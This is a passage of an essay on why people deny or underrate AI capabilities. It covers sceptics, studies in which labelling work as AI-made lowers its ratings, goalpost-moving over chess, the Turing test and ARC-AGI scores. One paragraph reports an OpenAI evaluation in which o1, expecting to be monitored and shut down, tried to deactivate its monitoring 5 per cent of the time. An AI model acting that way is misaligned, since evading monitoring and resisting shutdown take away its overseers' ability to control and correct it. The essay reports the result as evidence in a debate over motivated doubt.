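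But the reasoning he attributes to the "fake" camp consists of forecasts about technology and business, not denials of anything AI could do at the time. He says the camp believes that language models can't lead to superintelligence, that enlarging them brings diminishing returns, that these limits are permanent, and that investors won't get their money back. His main example, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, told him that AI "WILL DEFINITELY improve" but might need methods other than those behind chatbots. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus called the essay poorly considered, though he thought some of it was "dead-on".

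Benjamin Riley, a sceptic who writes about AI in education, gave a fuller classification in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, describing nine kinds of sceptic, including cognitive scientists, critics of AI art, teachers, and researchers who study technology and oppression. For nearly every kind, he asked whether its members believed that AI was fake. He answered "No" for all except the "neo-Luddite wing", where his answer was "Kind of". Teachers are the clearest example, because they wouldn't need to worry about students using AI to avoid thinking if it were fake. Willison (2024), whom Riley listed among the technical sceptics, thought the description sounded right. Karpf wrote in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate* that "AI is real, but the hype is manufactured", a position that fits neither of Newton's camps.

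Riley's list is good evidence that prominent sceptics rarely think AI is fake, but weaker evidence about what their readers think. Kagan-Kans found a post with more than 70,000 likes which said that ChatGPT doesn't know things and only "autocompletes sentences". Many of the people who liked it had probably never seen the careful version of the argument. Riley also knows many of the sceptics personally and counts Marcus as a friend, so he has a reason to describe them generously.

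### Whether party predicts belief

None of these writers measured whether people on the left have a lower opinion of AI's abilities than people on the right. Kagan-Kans cites an American Association of Political Consultants finding that 44 per cent of Republican consultants used AI for work every day, compared with 28 per cent of Democratic ones. This difference in behaviour may not reflect a difference in opinion, since a Democratic consultant might avoid AI because clients object to it. YouGov's partisan results do not answer the question either, because respondents seem to have used AI to insult the other party.

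Kagan-Kans thinks that left-wing politicians take AI more seriously than left-wing intellectuals do. Alex Bores, a Democrat in the New York state assembly, told him that voters come to him worried about AI's capabilities, not dismissive of them. If that is typical, dismissal may be more common among writers than among voters. A possible reason is that writers have positions to argue for, and in Little and Nunnari's experiments motivated reasoning was strongest in people who did. But this wouldn't explain a difference between left and right, since writers on both sides have positions to argue for.

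### Refusing to advertise, and playing down danger

Some critics worry that admitting AI's power helps the companies market it. Aftermath, a site that replied to Kagan-Kans from the left, cites Merchant's view that most of this conversation serves as advertising. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) develops the argument by contrasting AI with an ordinary moral panic, in which politicians and newspapers exaggerate the threat from some unpopular group. Much of the alarm about AI comes instead from the heads of the companies that build it. When they say their product could destroy civilisation, they imply that it is immensely powerful, which raises its market value. On this argument, protesters who treat "AI" as a single, unstoppable force help the companies they oppose.

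This may be true of some warnings, but a claim that AI is powerful can be good advertising and still be true. The worry gives critics a motive to keep quiet about what AI can do, and those who keep quiet for long enough, among friends who do the same, may come to believe that there is nothing to admit. Luccioni and LaCroix also have a better argument for caution, which doesn't depend on marketing. "AI" covers many different technologies, so evidence that one system can do something doesn't show that another can. A critic can be cautious in this way and still acknowledge what a particular model has done, such as writing a working program.

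Newton's opponents thought he was serving the industry too. Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences* accused him of echoing the industry's talking points to slander critics. If he was serving the industry, that would be a reason to trust his judgement less, but it would not affect whether ChatGPT had 300 million users.

People who want AI to advance quickly have the opposite temptation, to believe in its useful abilities and doubt its dangerous ones. In his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called preventing AI that could have saved lives a form of murder, and listed "existential risk" among the enemies of progress. Anyone who believes this has a moral reason to doubt evidence that a model is dangerous, because it would strengthen the case for slowing down. Solution aversion would predict more doubt from such a person than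 from someone who is happy to regulate AI.

An AI enthusiast might want to doubt a result from OpenAI's tests of its model o1, which Newton quotes. When the model was pursuing a goal and had reason to believe that it was being monitored and would be shut down, it tried to deactivate the monitoring 5 per cent of the time. The enthusiast can fairly object that OpenAI set up the situation to bring out bad behaviour, so the figure is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use. But if he concludes that the model wasn't capable of trying, he is making the same mistake as a critic who sees an AI-written program run and says that AI can't write code.

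## Lower ratings for work labelled as AI-made

Psychologists were studying distrust of machine judgement well before modern chatbots existed. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had participants choose whether their earnings would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the person. The researchers used "algorithm aversion" to mean preferring human judgement even where an algorithm does as well or better. They found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake. Someone who expects a computer to be either exactly right or broken has some reason to react this way to its first error, but no good reason to choose a human forecaster they have just seen do worse.

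Four years later, *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported the opposite. In six experiments, people estimating things like the popularity of songs followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. The preference was weaker when the alternative to the algorithm's advice was their own estimate. Experienced forecasters also relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

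*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) examines when people prefer AI to humans and when they don't. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers combined more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, and coders rated how capable AI seemed at each task and how much the task called for personal treatment. People preferred AI only when it seemed more capable than humans and the task didn't need to be tailored to an individual, such as forecasting a product's sales. So aversion seems to depend largely on what people believe AI can do. The analysis doesn't establish whether people's wishes affect those beliefs.

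*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), another meta-analysis, combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI (−0.21 standard deviations). It covers feelings about robots, willingness to follow financial advice, opinions of medical systems and much else, mostly in comparison with a human expert, so the average does not isolate how people rate the same work under different labels. The results ranged from −2.43 to 1.66, and a new study could plausibly find anything from a strong aversion to a strong preference. The average reaction was −0.53 where the AI performed worse than the human and −0.11, not reliably different from zero, where it performed better.

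Judgements of qualities such as competence and performance, which are the most relevant to capability denial, averaged −0.31 in studies from 2015 to 2019 and 0.02 in studies since 2020. Feelings about AI also became less negative but remained below zero, at −0.17. On average, then, participants in recent studies slightly disliked AI but did not rate its competence below a human's.

### The same work with two stated authors

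These averages mostly describe whom or what people prefer. To test whether people misjudge AI-made work, researchers can show everyone the same work and randomly vary only its stated author. Any difference in ratings, called the label effect, then can't come from the work itself.

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports the largest series of such experiments, 16 in all, with 27,491 participants. In the first, people read one of six ChatGPT poems on impermanence, regret or memory, believing that either ChatGPT or "a poet" had written it. They rated its quality, its creativity and their enjoyment of it from 1 to 7. Across all 16 experiments, which ran from March 2023 to June 2024, the AI label lowered ratings by an average of 6.2 per cent, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*.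 A text that would otherwise have scored 5 out of 7 would lose about 0.3 points.

The three researchers tried repeatedly to get rid of this penalty. They switched between poetry and prose and between first and third person, and replaced human characters with animals, aliens and robots. They gave the AI a name, a gender and a portrait. They had people first read an article about AI's impressive emotional or intellectual abilities. None of this reliably reduced the penalty, and an early sign that a human-sounding AI made it worse was not replicated in two further experiments. Saying that a person had written the text with AI's assistance did not help either. When the texts were prizewinning stories by human writers, ratings fell by 0.39 points whether the story was credited to AI alone or to a person who used AI.

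The penalty is persistent but small, and a single experiment can fail to detect it. The same researchers' 2023 working paper, *Art-ificial Intelligence*, found no meaningful label effect for short stories. In one of the later experiments, with 2,755 people, the AI label lowered enjoyment but had no clear effect on ratings of quality or creativity.

### What a lower rating measures

Raj pointed out in Dolan's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (2026) that the series does not address how good AI's writing is. The series also does not show whether participants thought AI writes badly, because most of the ratings measure other things along with skill.

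Ratings of enjoyment have the least to do with capability denial. A mother may prefer her child's birthday card to one from a shop while knowing that the shop's card is better drawn. A reader may enjoy a poem about regret less after learning that nobody felt the regret, and still think it well written. Raj and colleagues asked some participants to judge a text's artistry and others its objective quality and coherence, and the penalty for the AI label was about the same in both groups. But both groups then answered the same questions about how appealing the text was, so the result doesn't show whether people thought the AI's text was less coherent.

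Ratings of creativity are ambiguous, since some people think creativity requires intention or experience. Some scales add to the ambiguity. In the first of four experiments in *Humans as Creativity Gatekeepers* (Magni, Park and Chao, 2023), 131 students in Hong Kong saw six Australian Aboriginal paintings and were told, falsely, that AI had made three of them. They rated the "AI" paintings 3.43 out of 5 for creativity and the others 3.65. However, one of the three questions behind this score asked how authentic the painting was. An AI imitation of Aboriginal art is less authentic than a painting by an Aboriginal artist, so students who gave it a lower rating on that question were right to do so, given what they had been told.

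The same difficulty affects de Rooij's *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (2025), a meta-analysis of how AI labels affect ratings of pictures. The effect was small for feelings such as liking and awe, and for basic visual qualities such as colour. It was moderate for a category that combines skill with creativity and profundity, so the larger effect can't be attributed to doubts about skill alone.

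Reich and Teeny (2025), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?*, asked about ability more directly. Participants saw a piece of creative work presented as made by either AI or another person taking online surveys. They rated how able its maker was, and how far they thought they could have done better themselves. Each row below comes from a separate experiment with about 400 people, and all scores are out of 7.

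| Work | Maker's ability, AI label | Maker's ability, human label | "I could do better", AI label | "I could do better", human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke | 3.94 | 4.57 | 3.71 | 3.24 |
| Drawing | 4.63 | 5.78 | 4.07 | 3.00 |
| Poem | 3.88 | 4.56 | 3.74 | 2.91 |
| Story | 2.86 | 3.77 | 5.00 | 3.90 |

People rated the maker's ability lower, and their own higher, when they believed the maker was AI. The poem they read was by Robert Frost, so some participants presumably felt more able to outdo Frost because they thought a chatbot had written it. After reading a story, 23.5 per cent of those who thought AI had written it were willing to write one themselves, compared with 14.5 per cent of the others. This extra confidence was probably unjustified. In another experiment, people who had seen a cartoon caption labelled as AI-made rated their own captions funnier than other participants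 rated theirs, but three judges who didn't know which label each person had seen found no difference.

Lower ratings of the AI's ability are the closest result to capability denial in the label experiments, but there are other possible explanations. Participants in the joke experiment rated whether the writer had a sense of humour, and someone who thinks machines have no senses could give the AI a low score even if they found its joke funny. Participants in the drawing experiment rated whether the maker was good at drawing, which is a clearer measure of perceived ability. The gap was widest there, but people still rated the AI above the middle of the scale. The human in the comparison was also an ordinary survey-taker, so participants may have given the person extra credit for a surprisingly detailed pencil drawing rather than denying credit to the AI.

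The price people will pay can show whether they act on the opinions they express, though it is a poor measure of ability, because a collector will pay more for an original than for a perfect copy. *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025) gave 654 Americans most of a short story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Those who knew that AI wrote it rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower than those who thought Brown did. But both groups offered nearly the same amount of a 50-cent bonus to read the ending (the difference was 0.2 cents) and were willing to transcribe text for about as long to read it.

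The low ratings may therefore have been partly for show, like the partisan answers that shrink when researchers pay for accuracy, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Offers were 4.8 cents higher for each standard deviation increase in rating, so a drop of 0.28 standard deviations should have lowered them by only about 1.3 cents, a difference the experiment would probably have missed. Participants were also buying the end of a story they had already started, so they may have paid to find out what happened even if they thought the story was mediocre.

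### Effort and authorship

Many people seem to value how a work was made as well as the result. In four experiments by Magni and colleagues, with 2,039 participants in total, people consistently thought that AI had put less effort into work labelled as AI-made, but they only sometimes rated that work as less creative. Where the label lowered the creativity ratings, the belief about effort accounted for the drop.

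Believing that AI art takes less effort is different from denying AI's capabilities. If a program paints in ten seconds what would take an artist a week, that is a reason to be *more* impressed. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Will people embrace AI art?*, tested the role of effort by inventing a program called SuperPainter. They told 60 Chinese participants that it had cost 500 million yuan, had taken four years to develop and needed 30 to 40 minutes for each picture. Participants then rated paintings that they believed were by SuperPainter, ordinary AI or human artists, though AI had made them all. They gave better ratings to pictures that seemed to have taken more effort.

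Authorship matters to people for other reasons too. In Abel and Johnson's experiment, 37 per cent of participants said they would pay more for human writing. Of these, 81 per cent said human writing was more meaningful and 64 per cent said they cared about writers' livelihoods. People can hold either view without thinking AI writes badly. And if news of AI makes people value distinctively human traits more, as Santoro and Monin found, it could also make them value human authors more without lowering their opinion of AI.

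Raj and colleagues also favour an explanation based on authorship. Whenever they measured how authentic a text seemed, differences in perceived authenticity could account for the whole label effect. This is less informative than it sounds, because many readers use "authentic" to mean something close to "written by a human" when they describe a poem.

In McGuire's *Creative Collaboration With Artificial Intelligence Negatively Impacts Creator Reputation*, people rated work by a person and an AI about as highly as work by two people. But they thought less of a creator who had worked with AI, and assumed that he or she had tried less hard. This conflicts with Raj and colleagues' finding that AI assistance lowers ratings of the work. The results may differ because McGuire compared working with AI to working with another person, whereas Raj and colleagues compared it to working alone.

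### Feeling threatened

If people mark AI's work down to protect themselves, the label should have a larger effect on those who feel threatened. In an experiment with 120 participants, Zhang and colleagues found that a sense that AI poses an existential threat strengthened the bias against paintings labelled as AI-made. This supports the idea that the lower ratings are motivated, but not necessarily that the motive changes beliefs about AI's skill. Someone who fears AI may find its pictures unpleasant while recognising that they are well made.

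*Defending humankind*, a set of four experiments with 1,708 people, also attributes the lower ratings to a threat to the idea that humans are unique. People felt less awe at the same music or painting when it was labelled as AI-made, and thought it less creative. In one of the experiments, according to PsyPost's *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable* (2023), the whole effect came from people who believed that creativity belongs to humans alone. This fits the threat explanation, because these people have the most to defend. But anyone who sincerely holds that belief must also conclude that an AI's painting isn't creative, however good it looks, so the result would be much the same without a motive.

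Raj and colleagues measured identity threat directly in two experiments with about 1,800 people in total, and it did not explain the lower ratings in either. These experiments were much larger than Zhang and colleagues' and used writing instead of paintings, so threat may matter more for paintings than for writing, or its effect may be too small to show up reliably.

### Expecting AI's work to be worse

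A lower rating can also be a fair inference. Readers are never entirely sure how good a story is, so it makes sense for them to take some account of who wrote it. A simple version is

rating = w × impression of the work + (1 − w) × expectation of the author

where w, between 0 and 1, is how far the reader trusts her own impression. Suppose she trusts it a good deal (w = 0.8), and the story strikes her as a 5 out of 7. If she expects human writers to score 5 and AI to score 3.5, she will give the story 5 with a human label and 4.7 with an AI label. That is a 6 per cent drop, almost exactly the average that Raj and colleagues found, and it involves no wish at all.

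This explanation fits the cases where the label effect weakens. Zhang and colleagues found less bias when people judged work by objective scientific standards rather than artistic ones. Reich and Teeny found that an AI label raised people's confidence less when the task was summarising facts, where they thought AI was about as good as a person. Both results make sense if people expect AI to be better with facts than with art, but a motive could produce the same pattern, because people may take more pride in human art than in human summaries.

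In Raj and colleagues' series of studies, reading about AI's impressive abilities made no difference to the penalty for the AI label. This counts against the explanation that low expectations cause the penalty, because the reading should have raised those expectations. The articles may have been too general to change what people expected of a short story.

People may also rate work labelled as AI-made lower because they wrongly expect it to be worse. Abel and Johnson cite research in which people tended to prefer AI-made pictures when they didn't know who had made them. In one study of poetry, readers gave higher ratings to poems AI had actually written and lower ratings to poems they were told AI had written. A reader with outdated expectations would be in denial only if she learned that she had preferred AI's poems in a blind comparison and still insisted that AI can't write a decent poem.

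Researchers could separate these explanations by asking a question that has a right answer. Zhang and colleagues had 62 people rate their paintings without any labels. Researchers could show another group the same paintings with labels and pay them to guess those ratings accurately. Someone who enjoys AI art less, or thinks it took too little effort, would have no reason to guess low. If people still guessed too low for the "AI" pictures, they would be underrating the work itself, either from wishful thinking or from outdated information. If fear of AI made their guesses less accurate despite the payment, wishful thinking would be the likelier cause.

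### Logic and lies

Two studies from 2025 look at tasks where opinions are easier to check than they are in art. In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (Cun, Ren and colleagues, 2025), 129 people scored the logic of two texts on the same topic, one by AI and one by a human. The texts carried no labels, but about nine in ten people correctly guessed which was the AI's. Participants who had received no instruction in logic gave the AI text 3.56 on average and the human text 4.20. Those who had received some gave 3.46 and 3.78, a gap half as large, mostly because they scored the human text lower.

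Participants who preferred the AI's text praised its clear structure and evidence, while those who preferred the human's said the AI's lacked reasoning and examples. Cun and colleagues conclude that people's ratings depended on what they already thought of AI's reasoning. But participants compared two different texts, rather than the same text under different labels, and the human's may simply have been better argued. Reading a weak argument by an AI also gives someone some reason to think that AI argues badly. Those who praised the AI's evidence were mistaken, because the AI had made up the studies that impressed them.

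The other study, *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, is the lie-detection experiment in which a less accurate AI lowered people's opinion of AI. The AI was right 89 per cent of the time for some of the 373 participants and 54 per cent for the rest. Participants followed the more accurate AI more closely. But the more confident the AI was, the more they deviated from its judgements, especially when it said that someone was lying. Their changes either made the judgements less accurate or did nothing to improve them.

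People were reluctant to believe the AI partly because they overestimated their own ability to spot lies. Logg and colleagues similarly found that an algorithm's advice appeals less to people when the alternative is their own estimate. The researchers who ran the experiment also point out that people usually assume others are honest, and that calling someone a liar is socially risky. The rating scale may have contributed too, because cautious people whose answers stay near the middle will differ most from the AI's most confident verdicts. Every verdict in the experiment came from an AI, so people might have been just as reluctant to believe a human expert who was equally sure that a stranger was lying.

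## Changing the test after a machine passes it

Someone who doesn't want to give a machine credit for passing a test of intelligence or skill can admit that it passed, then decide that the test was never a good one and replace it. AI researchers call this moving the goalposts and have complained about it for decades.

### Where the complaint comes from

In a 1950 paper on programming a computer to play chess, written before any machine could play well, the mathematician Claude Shannon noted that people generally think skilful chess requires thinking. He argued that a machine that played well would therefore force them either to admit that machines might think or to narrow what they meant by "thinking".

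The best-known version is "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", usually credited to the computer scientist Larry Tesler. The earliest printed source Tesler lists is *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) by Douglas Hofstadter, who called it Tesler's Theorem. But in *Adages and Coinages*, Tesler says he was misquoted and that he said, in about 1970, "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". Hofstadter probably heard the remark from Tesler himself, because they had been friends since their first week at Stanford, according to the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Lawrence G. "Larry" Tesler* (2013). Both versions were printed years after Tesler made the remark, so either man could have misremembered it.

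The misquotation is a joke about a research field that never gets lasting credit for its successes. Tesler's own version is about what people mean by intelligence. He explains that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they conclude that whatever a machine or an animal can do must not be intelligence. Santoro and Monin later found a similar revaluing of human traits in experiments, but Tesler offered his adage without data.

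Pamela McCorduck's history of AI, *Machines Who Think* (1979, usually cited in the 2004 edition), describes the same pattern. In her account, whenever a computer did something new, such as play good checkers, critics replied that it wasn't thinking. McCorduck knew many of the field's founders and saw the quarrel largely from their side. Neither she nor Tesler counted how many of those critics had earlier said that the task *would* show thinking.

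### The argument and its premises

To show motivated reasoning, the complaint needs four premises:

1. Someone offered a test as sufficient for intelligence, meaning that any machine that passed it would be intelligent.
2. A machine passed the test.
3. The same person then replaced it with a harder one.
4. They replaced it to avoid the conclusion that the machine was intelligent.

People often propose a test as a necessary condition for intelligence without claiming that passing it is sufficient. A driving examiner who turns away anyone with bad eyesight hasn't promised a licence to everyone who sees well. Similarly, a critic who says "it can't even play chess" hasn't agreed that a machine that can play chess is intelligent.

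The two tests may also come from different people. If one critic proposed chess as the test in 1960 and another proposed poetry in 2020, neither has changed position. An AI researcher who has heard both over a long career will still feel as if a critic changed the test.

Even when one person does change the test, she may have an honest reason. Suppose she thinks that a machine with general intelligence would have a 90 per cent chance of beating the world chess champion, and a machine without it a 5 per cent chance. A win is then strong evidence of general intelligence, because it is 18 times as likely with general intelligence as without it. If she learns that the winning machine used a method that works only for chess, she should make the 5 per cent estimate much higher. If she raised it to 90 per cent, a win would be equally likely with or without general intelligence, so it would not be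 evidence of either.

The argument that a machine's success shows the test was flawed is easy to abuse. Someone who is certain that machines can't think can use it to dismiss any result, which means he was never offering a real test. A critic is more likely to be arguing honestly if he can explain how the machine passed without the quality the test was meant to measure, and if other people can check the explanation.

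Changing the test after a machine passes it isn't necessarily capability denial. A person who says that chess doesn't require intelligence has accepted that the machine can play chess. Changing the test becomes denial when someone uses the new standard to play down what the machine did, or to insist that it can't do other things it has been shown to do.

### Chess and Deep Blue

In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter guessed that only a generally intelligent program would beat everyone at chess, and that such a program might get bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry.

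In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½ in a six-game match. It examined about 200 million positions a second and scored them by rules its programmers had worked out with help from strong players, but it could not discuss poetry or even play checkers.

Hofstadter had already changed his mind by then. When an earlier version of Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov in 1996, he told the New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. This is the closest the history of chess comes to the full charge, since the same man made the prediction and then dropped the test. But he could explain exactly how the machine had won without general intelligence, and he was right. IBM agreed with him, answering "no" on its website to the question of whether Deep Blue used artificial intelligence, although the company had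 strong commercial reasons to say yes.

Hofstadter had a motive to deny AI's capabilities. In a 2023 interview he said that the prospect of AI overtaking humanity terrified him, that he hated it, and that he thought about it practically every day. Yet by then he had come to believe it might well happen. If he had formed his opinions out of fear, he should have found a reason to dismiss chatbots as well.

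John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", complained instead in *Science* in 1997 that computer chess had developed much as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies to race. He thought chess could have taught researchers something about intelligence if they had cared less about winning. On this view, chess was a reasonable test until people began building machines only to pass it.

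Kasparov came closest to denying Deep Blue's capability. He found some of its moves in the second game so human that he suggested a person had intervened. He had more to lose than anyone, which makes a motive plausible, but IBM had also given him grounds for suspicion by not handing over the machine's records when he asked. He later spoke of Deep Blue with more respect.

Some observers proposed Go as the new test. Two months after the match, a New York Times article suggested that a computer victory over a human Go champion would be a sign that AI was becoming as good as the real thing. An astrophysicist quoted in the article thought this might take a hundred years. AlphaGo beat a human champion in 2016, but like Deep Blue, it could not discuss poetry. Go was a sensible choice in 1997 because Deep Blue's method played it very badly, but the people who proposed it made the same mistake that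 Hofstadter had made about chess.

### The Turing test

Alan Turing came closer than most to offering a sufficient test. In his 1950 imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then decides which is the person. Turing argued that if interrogators can't tell the two apart, they have no grounds for calling only the person intelligent. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes of questioning.

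In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran this version of the game with 126 undergraduates and 158 people from a website that pays for survey answers. In each game, an interrogator chatted with a human and an AI at the same time for up to five minutes. The table shows how often interrogators picked the AI as the human over 1,023 games.

| System | Picked as the human |
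|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a character | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, told to play a character | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, minimal instructions | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal instructions | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal instructions | 21% |

The character was a somewhat introverted 19-year-old who liked video games, used slang and mostly replied in fewer than five words. Interrogators who were only guessing would have picked every system as the human about half the time, so ELIZA's low score shows that they could spot a weak machine. They picked GPT-4.5 over the real person nearly three times out of four, more often than if they had been unable to tell the two apart.

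One objection is that GPT-4.5 passed because of the character it was told to play. Jones and Bergen reply that it had to seem more human than an actual person in every game, which it couldn't do by superficial tricks alone. This reply is not entirely convincing, because the interrogators' most common reasons for their verdicts concerned the style of the messages. A student who wrote in careful, complete sentences could easily lose to a machine that wrote casually. Interrogators tested the witnesses' knowledge and reasoning in only 12 per cent of games, while 61 per cent included small talk. The conversations were also short, with a median of eight messages.

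Jones and Bergen themselves conclude that the test measures humanlikeness and isn't a direct test of intelligence. Philosophers had been saying since at least 1964 that human judges are too easily fooled for the test to prove much. If such doubts had first appeared in 2025, they would look very much like moving the goalposts. Gary Marcus said something similar to the philosophers in the New Yorker in 2014, after a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy persuaded a third of the judges at an event in London that it was human. He proposed replacing the test with a program that could watch any television show and answer questions about it. Anyone who held that view in 2014 could be unimpressed by the 2025 result without changing position.

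The same is true of people who wanted a harder version of the test. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet on whether a machine would pass a Turing test by 2029. Their rules required each judge to interview each candidate for two hours. A sceptic who considers five minutes too short can point to those rules, which predate GPT-4.5 by more than 20 years and so were not written to exclude it.

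The interrogators did change one standard. Turing imagined them setting chess problems and sums, but by 2025 computers were so good at both that such questions would have been little use. Some of the most accurate interrogators instead recognised the human by what he or she didn't know. They had changed the test because machines had passed the old one, but they didn't need a motive to protect human pride, since they were only trying to work out which witness was the person.

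### The ARC-AGI puzzles

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, published the first ARC puzzles in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns something new, rather than how much it has memorised. When he and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched a $1 million prize for solving the puzzles in 2024, he argued that models such as GPT-4o essentially memorised patterns, according to The Decoder's *$1 million ARC Prize aims to refocus researchers on general AI research*.

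The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that grew out of the contest, has published three versions of the test. ARC Prize's *Blog* gives the dates of the later two, and its *Results* gives the best scores.

| Version | Published | An earlier score | Best score, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 30% (contest winners, 2023) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 24% (contest winner, 2025) | 95.8% |
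| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Under 1% (two leading models, spring 2026) | 100% |

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small video games. Players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored the 100 per cent in a set-up that let it carry its reasoning over from one move to the next. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it scored 70.3 per cent in the foundation's standard set-up, which gives every company's model the same conditions. The best score in the standard set-up was 81.2 per cent, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

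The makers' descriptions of the test invite the charge of moving the goalposts. ARC Prize has said that the benchmark "measures general intelligence", and a reader might reasonably take this to mean that a machine with full marks has general intelligence. But when OpenAI's model o3 became the first to do well on the original puzzles, in December 2024, Chollet wrote that passing was not the same as achieving artificial general intelligence (AGI). He wrote that AGI would have arrived when it became impossible to invent tasks that were easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. He would have been more persuasive if he had published this rule well before o3's result, but it still commits him to a condition under which he would concede.

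The foundation also started replacing ARC-AGI-2 before a machine had passed it. It was already reporting on a preview of ARC-AGI-3 in August 2025, and that year's winning contest entry solved only 24 per cent of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). ARC-AGI-2 came out three months after o3's success, so its timing better fits the charge that tests are changed once a machine passes them.

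ARC Prize announced in 2025 that five leading AI companies were sponsoring the development of ARC-AGI-3, so it has no obvious reason to want their models to fail. It does have an interest in always having a test that nobody has beaten, because otherwise there would be little reason to hold a contest. This could lead it to release harder tests than anyone needs, but not to deny the results on the old ones, and it has published those results itself.

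The makers also say what they think each pass shows. According to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), Knoop thinks the first pass marked the arrival of models that reason, and the second the arrival of agents that write software well. He expected a pass on the third version to show that agents could work in unfamiliar, open-ended settings. People who change a test to avoid a conclusion don't usually announce in advance what the next pass will mean.

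The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) presented the rising scores on ARC-AGI-2 as another case of AI developers optimising for a test. The suspicion was fair, because the highest score it reported, 75 per cent, was on puzzles that anyone could look up. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that a contest entry has since solved 91 per cent of a hidden set without internet access, which makes the suspicion harder to maintain.

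After GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, EconoTimes said in October 2026 that the score left open whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of AGI, which concerns economically valuable work. OpenAI had published that definition in 2018, before Chollet published his first ARC puzzle, so EconoTimes was not adding a new requirement after the model passed.

The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. According to Faisal, it will test whether AI can come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones. The models in Epoch AI's experiment failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one, which is independent evidence that this is a real weakness and not an excuse.

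### Judging machines too harshly

A test can also be unfair from the start. In 2013 the philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" for the mistake of defining a mental ability by how humans do it while exaggerating how well they do it. He was writing about comparisons between humans and animals, and later wrote about a similar bias in judgements of machines. For example, someone might say that a chatbot can't reason because irrelevant details mislead it, forgetting how often such details mislead people.

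*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes two further mistakes. The first, "auxiliary oversight", is to assume that a model lacks an ability because it failed a test, when something else may have caused the failure. Similarly, a student who knows the material can fail an exam because of nerves.

In one example, researchers found that people beat language models at matching subjects with verbs in complicated sentences. But only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, gave models a few worked examples first, the models did as well as the people or better.

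It isn't always clear what counts as a distraction. Language models did well at puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?", then did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Critics concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Defenders replied that a shuffled alphabet requires counting, which the models were bad at without a programming tool. Both could be right. A model that needs help to count can still grasp an analogy, but a wrong answer is equally unhelpful to the user whichever skill failed.

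ARC-AGI-3 is a more recent case. OpenAI says in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that it was puzzled when GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly at simple games. The model's score tripled when OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. With these changes, it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official set-up. OpenAI wanted a higher score, but ARC Prize later measured a similar effect itself in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent when it could reuse its earlier reasoning. The standard score is still useful for comparing companies' models, but it is a poor guide to the most a model can do.

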